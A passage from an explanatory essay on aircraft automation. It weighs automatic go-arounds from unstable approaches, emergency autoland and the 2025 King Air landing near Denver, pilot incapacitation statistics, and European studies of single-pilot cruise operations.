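Miami is an extreme case, and a rule covering every unstable approach would mostly apply to milder ones. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) uses round figures: 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and 3 percent of those are abandoned. The second column combines these figures, and the first combines the lower estimate of unstable approaches with the higher estimate of compliance.

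| Per 1,000 approaches | 3.5% unstable, 5% of them abandoned | 4% unstable, 3% of them abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable approaches | 35 | 40 |
| Abandoned by crews | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Abandoned under an automatic rule | 35 | 40 |
| Additional go-arounds | 33 | 39 |

An airport with 600 arrivals a day would have 20 to 23 more go-arounds a day. Some aircraft would go around twice. If second approaches were unstable as often as first ones, this would happen to only one or two aircraft per 1,000 approaches, but more often in a strong, gusty wind, when the airport already has trouble handling its traffic. Crews would probably fly more carefully to avoid triggering the system, so these numbers are an upper estimate.

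About one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, according to the crews that Blajev and Curtis surveyed. For example, the aircraft may exceed one of its limits, such as the maximum speed for a flap setting. At that rate, the rule would add three or four such outcomes per 1,000 approaches.

To compare this with the landings avoided, let *p* be the chance of an adverse event after a stable approach. By the CAA's ratio, the chance after a continued unstable approach is about 90*p*. Going around and then landing from a stable approach carries a risk of about 0.1 + *p*, so the rule reduces the number of events only if

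90*p* > 0.1 + *p*

which means that *p* must be above about 0.0011, or one event in 900 stable approaches. The CAA's notice does not give *p*. The comparison is also crude, because it counts a brief flap overspeed the same as a tail strike. But it shows that a ratio of 80 or 100 does not by itself prove that every unstable approach should end in a go-around.

The worst outcomes matter more than the average ones. Blajev and Curtis reviewed 64 go-arounds from 2000 to 2012 that had led to published investigations, and rated 18 as high risk, 25 as moderate and 21 as carrying no risk from the go-around itself. They did not choose the cases at random, so the cases show what can go wrong but cannot be used to calculate a rate.

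A go-around carries a higher risk of loss of control than other phases of flight, relative to the time spent in it. Engines mounted under the wings push the nose up when thrust increases, and the acceleration can make pilots feel that the nose is rising more than it is. At Kazan, Russia, in 2013, the crew of a Boeing 737 started a go-around from an unstable approach, and doing so disconnected the autopilot. The nose rose steeply, the captain pushed it down too far, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 50 people on board. An autopilot is not subject to such illusions, so a go-around that the machine both started and flew might be safer in this respect than one flown by hand.

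Blajev and Curtis list mid-air collision and flight into terrain as possible outcomes of a go-around. The CAA does not normally accept busy airspace as an excuse for landing, because controllers' procedures allow for go-arounds. But someone still has to tell the controller promptly, and an automatic system would start the climb before the crew had said anything.

Unnecessary automatic go-arounds could leave an aircraft low on fuel. Jet airliners normally plan to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel in reserve, and another circuit might use 10 or 15 minutes' worth. One unnecessary go-around rarely creates an emergency, but a second or third could. This is one of the easier problems to solve, since the aircraft measures its fuel and the system could switch itself off after one attempt.

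A narrower trigger would avoid much of the added risk. If it responded only to the worst tenth of unstable approaches, it would add about four go-arounds per 1,000 approaches instead of 39, and each would prevent more harm on average. Identifying those approaches would require better criteria than airlines use now. The NASA study *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft* addresses this problem. Blajev and Curtis also concluded that the Foundation's existing guidance might encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk.

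Even a perfect stability check at 500 feet would miss many accidents. Curtis reports in *Go Around Decision Making* that, among 520 landing excursions, 37 percent of the overruns and 66 percent of the veer-offs followed a stable approach. The CAA therefore wants crews to monitor stability until landing. An automatic system that did the same would have to start go-arounds at the heights where a mistaken one is most dangerous.

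### Between an alert and a takeover

A designer could stop short of a fully automatic go-around in several ways:

| Design | What the crew gets | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A spoken "unstable" | The approach continues |
| Alert with countdown | The seconds left before the last safe point to go around | The approach continues |
| Action unless refused | The same countdown, and a button to cancel | The aircraft goes around |

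A countdown uses up height, and much more of it on a steep approach. Greg Marshall of the Flight Safety Foundation told Premium on Safety that most properly loaded aircraft can safely go from idle thrust to a good climb from 300 feet, even when descending at twice the normal rate. If the countdown has to end by then, it must start at these heights:

| Length of countdown | At a normal 700 feet a minute | At 2,100 feet a minute, as at Miami |
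|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 360 feet | 480 feet |
| 10 seconds | 420 feet | 660 feet |

A five-second countdown starting at the usual 500-foot check would just fit. A ten-second countdown would need an earlier check on the steepest approaches, which matter most. Even five seconds leaves no margin at Miami's rate of descent, which was three times normal and so outside the conditions Marshall described.

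Inagaki's conditions for machine authority are that there is too little time to ask the pilot and that the data are good enough to determine the right action. The two are hard to satisfy together in a go-around decision. At 1,000 feet there is time to ask, so a prompt should usually be enough. By 300 feet there is hardly any time, but the machine may still lack data on a hazard that makes landing the better choice.

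The benefit of a right of refusal depends on why crews continue. It would work well for a crew that had not noticed the problem, or had noticed but kept putting off the decision. A captain determined to land would press the button to refuse. Blajev and Curtis treat much of the non-compliance as intentional, so a go-around that starts unless the crew refuses it might prevent far fewer unstable landings than the calculation above assumes. Still, pressing a button is a more deliberate act than carrying on. An airline could review each refusal and ask what specific hazard justified it, as the CAA wants crews to ask themselves.

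The design could also require both pilots to refuse a go-around. At Roanoke, and perhaps at Miami, the first officer might then have withheld consent without taking the controls from the captain. A junior pilot's objection would then have a practical effect, but one mistaken pilot could impose a go-around on a captain with a good reason to land. Airlines that let either pilot call for a go-around have accepted that risk in principle.

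Aircraft without pilots on board have abandoned approaches on their own. In July 2013, the X-47B, an experimental US Navy drone, detected a fault in one of its navigation computers while approaching an aircraft carrier and diverted to an airfield ashore. An equipment fault is easier to define than a badly flown approach, and the drone had no captain on board who might have had a reason to land that the computer could not take into account.

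## What happens when the pilot cannot act?

Pilot-initiated automation fails when no pilot is able to start it. An unconscious captain can neither press a go-around switch nor refuse a go-around that the machine starts. The main objection to a machine takeover is that it may overrule the pilot's plan, and this does not apply when the pilot is unconscious. Detecting that the pilot cannot act is the hard part. Some light and business aircraft have a system that detects this and then lands the aircraft, while airlines rely on a second pilot.

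### How emergency autoland works

Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, introduced its Autoland system in 2019. Unlike the autoland that an airline crew selects, it chooses the airport and prepares the aircraft for landing by itself. Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, describes a version for a single-engined turboprop that American and European regulators approved in September 2026. Other models differ in detail, but the sequence is broadly this:

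1. *Activation.* Anyone on board can press a dedicated button. The system can also activate itself, either because the pilot has stopped operating the aircraft and does not answer prompts, or in connection with an automatic emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure.
2. *Choice of airport.* The computer compares the weather, terrain, fuel and available runways, and calculates a route. It needs a runway with a satellite-guided approach.
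3. *Radio calls.* A synthetic voice tells air traffic control that the pilot is incapacitated and where the aircraft is going. Screens tell the passengers what is happening.
4. *Approach.* The aircraft descends, circling if it is too high, and the system sets the flaps and landing gear.
5. *Landing.* The system flares, touches down and brakes to a stop on the runway.
6. *Shutdown.* It stops the engine, so that nobody climbs out near a turning propeller.

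A pilot can cancel all this at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect switch or the autopilot key on the panel. The six questions give different answers for the two ways of starting it:

| | Someone presses the button | The system activates itself |
|---|---|---|
| Does a task pass? | Yes, the whole flight | Yes, the whole flight |
| Who detects the need? | A person on board | Machine |
| Who decides? | A person on board | Machine, by a rule the designer fixed |
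| Did the pilot arm it? | No | No |
| Can the pilot refuse or override? | Yes | Yes |
| Which way does the task pass? | To the machine | To the machine |

Automatic activation is adaptive by any of the definitions. When it follows unanswered prompts, the machine is also clearly taking over because of the pilot's condition, though its test of that condition is crude because it detects only whether the pilot does anything. Activation by button is harder to classify because a passenger may be the one who presses it.

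Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in October that the system was available on more than 15 models, from piston-engined aircraft to twin-engined jets, and had landed an aircraft in a real emergency once. These models are light and business aircraft, many of which one pilot may legally fly alone.

No airliner in service appears to have an equivalent, although airliners have several of the parts. They can land automatically and avoid other traffic, and the Airbus A350 can start an emergency descent by itself if the cabin loses pressure. They lack a computer that chooses an airport without the crew, a way to lower the landing gear without a pilot, and a trigger that regulators have accepted.

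### The King Air over Colorado

On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 turboprop left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. The aircraft's emergency systems engaged when the cabin altitude, the height at which the outside air is as thin as the air in the cabin, passed a set limit. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed, while its radio messages referred to pilot incapacitation. Nobody was hurt.

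Early reports repeated the radio messages and said the pilots could not fly. The operator corrected them, but its correction also caused some confusion. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* attributes the landing to the crew's "conservative judgment". Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) explains more clearly that the system activated automatically and the pilots then "consciously elected" to leave it in control.

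| Account | How the system started | Condition of the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's radio messages | Not stated | Incapacitated |
| FAA | Not stated, but after the pilot lost contact with controllers | Not stated |
| Garmin | Not stated | Not stated |
| Operator | By itself, because of the cabin altitude | Conscious, and willing to let it land |

The operator's account reconciles "automatic engagement" with "crew decision", because the system engaged itself and the crew then chose to leave it on. This is management by exception, in which the crew could veto the automation but did not. The operator also cited cloud, icing, mountains and the fact that the pilots could leave the system on or switch it off but not use only part of it.

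Almost everything known about what happened in the cockpit comes from the operator, which has an interest in how its pilots appear. In a statement in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, the FAA says it is investigating but does not explain why the pilot lost contact. The NTSB said only that it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate, according to a news text reposted in *La prima volta dell'Autoland*. Neither agency appears to have published findings. One detail that fits the operator's account comes from Thurber (2025), *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, which reports that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough for a crew to manage without cabin pressure.

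### How much can one landing prove?

The flight showed that the whole sequence can work outside a test, in mountainous country and with real air traffic. Because neither pilot was incapacitated, it did not show that the system can recognise incapacitation.

This case is hard to classify in the false-takeover calculation because the sensor correctly detected a loss of pressure, but the message about the pilots was wrong. The trigger measured the state of the aircraft, as alpha floor does, and the loss of pressure was taken as a sign that the pilots might be unable to fly. That is a reasonable precaution at 23,000 feet, where a person without supplemental oxygen can think clearly for only a few minutes. A healthy pilot can cancel the takeover, but one who is losing consciousness may not notice that it is needed. A more accurate message would have reported the loss of pressure and, if true,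 that the pilots had not responded.

A single success is weak statistical evidence of the system's reliability. Even if its true success rate were only 5 percent, it would have a one in twenty chance of succeeding on the first attempt, so a 95 percent confidence limit rules out only success rates below 5 percent.

The lack of a recorded rescue of an unconscious pilot is not surprising either. Suppose that 2,500 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, and that pilots become incapacitated 0.45 times per million hours, a figure that comes from airline pilots. The expected number of cases a year is

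2,500 × 200 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.225

or one about every four and a half years. Private pilots may be less healthy than airline pilots, which would raise the number, but the fleet was also much smaller for most of the time since 2020.

Garmin designed the system mainly for a pilot who cannot fly, though these two pilots could fly and chose to use it to reduce their work in an emergency. Their decision may well have been right, but it meant accepting the airport and route the computer selected, and letting controllers clear the way for an emergency that was partly fictitious. Designers could offer conscious pilots a version that flies the same approach and lets them choose the airport and talk on the radio.

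### The second pilot

An airliner's present safeguard is another person who can fly it. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*, a study that Dutch and German aerospace researchers carried out for EASA, give the rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. (Their conclusion has 0.45 per 10 million, apparently a slip.) If two pilots' illnesses were independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour would be

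0.00000045² ≈ 0.0000000000002

or about one in 5 trillion. As with two autopilots, everything depends on independence. In 2005, the cabin of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise, and both pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew on until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died. An automatic descent might have saved them. The Germanwings crash of 2015 was a different failure, because the co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately flew into a mountain. A system that any pilot can switch off would not have stopped him.

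The medical rules for pilots are based on a much smaller benefit than the multiplication suggests. Under a method that the International Civil Aviation Organization recommends, a second pilot reduces the risk from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. This figure allows for the possibility that the healthy pilot will not take over in time.

A pilot's collapse is usually obvious to the other pilot. To catch subtler incapacitation, crews learn to suspect it if a colleague fails to respond properly to two calls, or to one call while the aircraft is deviating significantly from its normal path (the rule of two communications). In a 1971 experiment with simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect it, with an average of 90 seconds. An aircraft on the glideslope would descend 1,050 feet in 90 seconds, so if the flying pilot became confused at 1,000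 feet, a colleague with the average detection time would not notice before the aircraft reached the runway.

This comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because routine calls on an approach require answers and an unstable flight path attracts attention. Incapacitation is also less common on the approach than in longer phases of flight. In a 1991 survey of airline pilots, 42 percent of cases occurred en route, 18 percent in the climb, 17 percent in the descent and 11 percent on the ramp. About 11 percent occurred at all other times, including the approach and landing.

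Pilots report far more incapacitation than the medical statistics show. Rutten and colleagues analysed 6,300 replies to a survey of European pilots in late 2023. On average, respondents had taken control because a colleague was totally incapacitated once in 10,000 flight hours, more than 200 times the rate in the medical statistics. A few very high answers may have raised the average, and pilots who had seen a case were probably more likely to reply. But many respondents counted events that medical statistics leave out. Of the 4,161 who described a type of incapacitation or impairment, 39 percent mentioned fatigue, often meaning that someone had fallen asleep, and 28 percent mentioned stomach illness.

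### Could a machine notice as quickly?

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. A monitor would then have to do the resting pilot's job. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) uses the 90-second average from the 1971 experiment as the standard for this monitor.

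The 2024 report describes a monitor of this kind that Boeing already has on airliners. If the crew has not used the mode control panel, certain other cockpit controls or the radio switches for a set time, the monitor displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE". It only warns the pilots and does not take control. It does not operate below 20,000 feet, during a climb or with the flaps out, so it gives no protection on an approach. Airbus worked on a similar device in the early 2000s. A trial with 28 pilots on 28 flights suggested that control inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue, and that the device might also need to track eye movements.

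Such monitors have a weakness in cruise, when a healthy pilot may have nothing to do for a long time. Railways deal with this by making drivers respond regularly to a dead man's switch. To match the co-pilot's average of 90 seconds, a cockpit version would have to prompt the pilot about every three minutes, since a sudden collapse would occur on average halfway between prompts. A pilot alone for two and a half hours would have to answer 50 prompts. Train drivers can also learn to respond automatically while drowsy. In a 2003 accident at Waterfall, Australia, the foot pedal stayed down after the driver became incapacitated.

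Sensors that measure the pilot's body do not need the pilot to respond, but reducing their false alarms makes them slower. Rutten and colleagues write that an algorithm specific enough to avoid most false alarms may take several minutes to reliably detect that a pilot is asleep or dead. Cameras can measure eyelid closure without touching the pilot, but sunglasses and changing light interfere with them. Electrodes are more accurate, but the researchers expect pilots to reject them. European privacy law may also prevent airlines from using individual medical data this way.

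A co-pilot can notice many signs at once, such as pale skin, sweating or a strange entry in the flight computer, and can ask a question to find out more. The study found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot, but if they did so every 15 minutes, they would find an unconscious pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

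The 2024 report classes a failure to detect incapacitation as "major", which allows it to happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. Whether a monitor meets that target depends greatly on what counts as incapacitation:

| Rate used | Incapacitations per million hours | Share the monitor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Medical statistics | 0.45 | All of them |
| Pilots' survey, total incapacitation | 100 | 10 percent |

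At the medical rate, an aircraft with no monitor would meet the target, because at most 0.45 cases per million hours could go undetected and the limit is 10. This is a good reason to doubt that "major" is strict enough for an aircraft whose only alert pilot has collapsed. The target makes more sense if the monitor must also detect pilots who fall asleep, as Rutten and colleagues recommend.

### Flying the cruise alone

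The European researchers also tested the idea in two simulators. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) had nine crews each fly two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In both, the captain left to rest and the first officer flew alone. A passenger then fell ill in one scenario, and the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems, one after the other, in the other scenario. The captain could return about two minutes after the first officer called, but had to wait another 15 minutes before taking part in decisions, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

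In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer started a diversion without waiting for the captain. The crew later corrected the choice of airport in four of those eight. One first officer headed for Lisbon although a notice had closed the runway in the favourable direction, so the aircraft would have had to land with a strong tailwind. The error was discovered when the captain returned. Other first officers postponed the decision. One continued towards Iceland after the double hydraulic failure, moving further from the airports in Britain while the captain recovered from simulated sleep.

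Pilots called the 15-minute rule artificial, and few could keep to it. Nine crews are too few to estimate an error rate, and the study had no comparison group with both pilots present throughout. The results do show that the arrangement goes wrong because the pilot who is awake has to either decide without a check or lose time.

The other experiment, in an A320 simulator, looked at fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia. Eighty percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. When an engine caught fire after the second pilot had returned, crews handled it as well as they did without a single-pilot period, although they found it hard to work as a team again.

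Neither experiment simulated an incapacitated pilot, which would be the most severe test. The study's figures allow a rough estimate. If detection took 90 seconds, the return to the cockpit 2 minutes and recovery from sleep 15 minutes, the aircraft would fly for 18.5 minutes without a fully alert pilot, covering 148 nautical miles at 480 knots. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, in which case the aircraft would cover 308 nautical miles.

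The 2024 report lists an emergency descent, a collision avoidance manoeuvre and the response to a fire among the actions the automation would have to take by itself during that time. A sleeping pilot could not be counted on to help with a sudden loss of pressure, because a person at 35,000 feet has only 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask. Removing a pilot from the cockpit therefore requires more machine-initiated automation, even if designers would otherwise prefer to leave decisions to the crew.

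The final report concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying the cruise with one pilot would be as safe as flying it with two. This is weaker than finding the idea unsafe, and the title of AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) is stronger than the evidence supports. The main obstacles were detecting incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking and sleep inertia. Fatigue and the lone pilot's need for a toilet were further problems. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would solve the problems.

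### The "smart cockpit" and Airbus's trials

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop the technology for aircraft that still have two pilots. Its "smart cockpit" would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation, and protect against security threats. The agency would consider smaller crews only after such systems had shown a safety benefit in ordinary two-pilot flying. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had planned to decide on smaller crews in 2027. Meanwhile, the agency is working on AI requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

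Airbus has tested some of what an airliner would need. In January 2023, it announced trials of a set of functions called DragonFly on an A350-1000 test aircraft. In a simulation of the crew being incapacitated during cruise, the aircraft worked out a diversion that accounted for terrain, weather and restricted airspace, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. DragonFly also included automatic landing using cameras and other sensors, intended for runways without the radio beams that ordinary autoland needs. These functions are close to those of Garmin's system, but on a much larger aircraft. However, DragonFly was a demonstrator with test pilots on board, and a simulated emergency does not show how well an aircraft could detect a real one.

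Two pilots would make detection easier, because the aircraft would need to divert only if neither answered. If a healthy pilot missed one prompt in 100, both would miss the same prompt by chance once in 10,000, and more often if smoke or a difficult failure distracted them both. The system would have time to repeat the prompt in cruise, but not on final approach.
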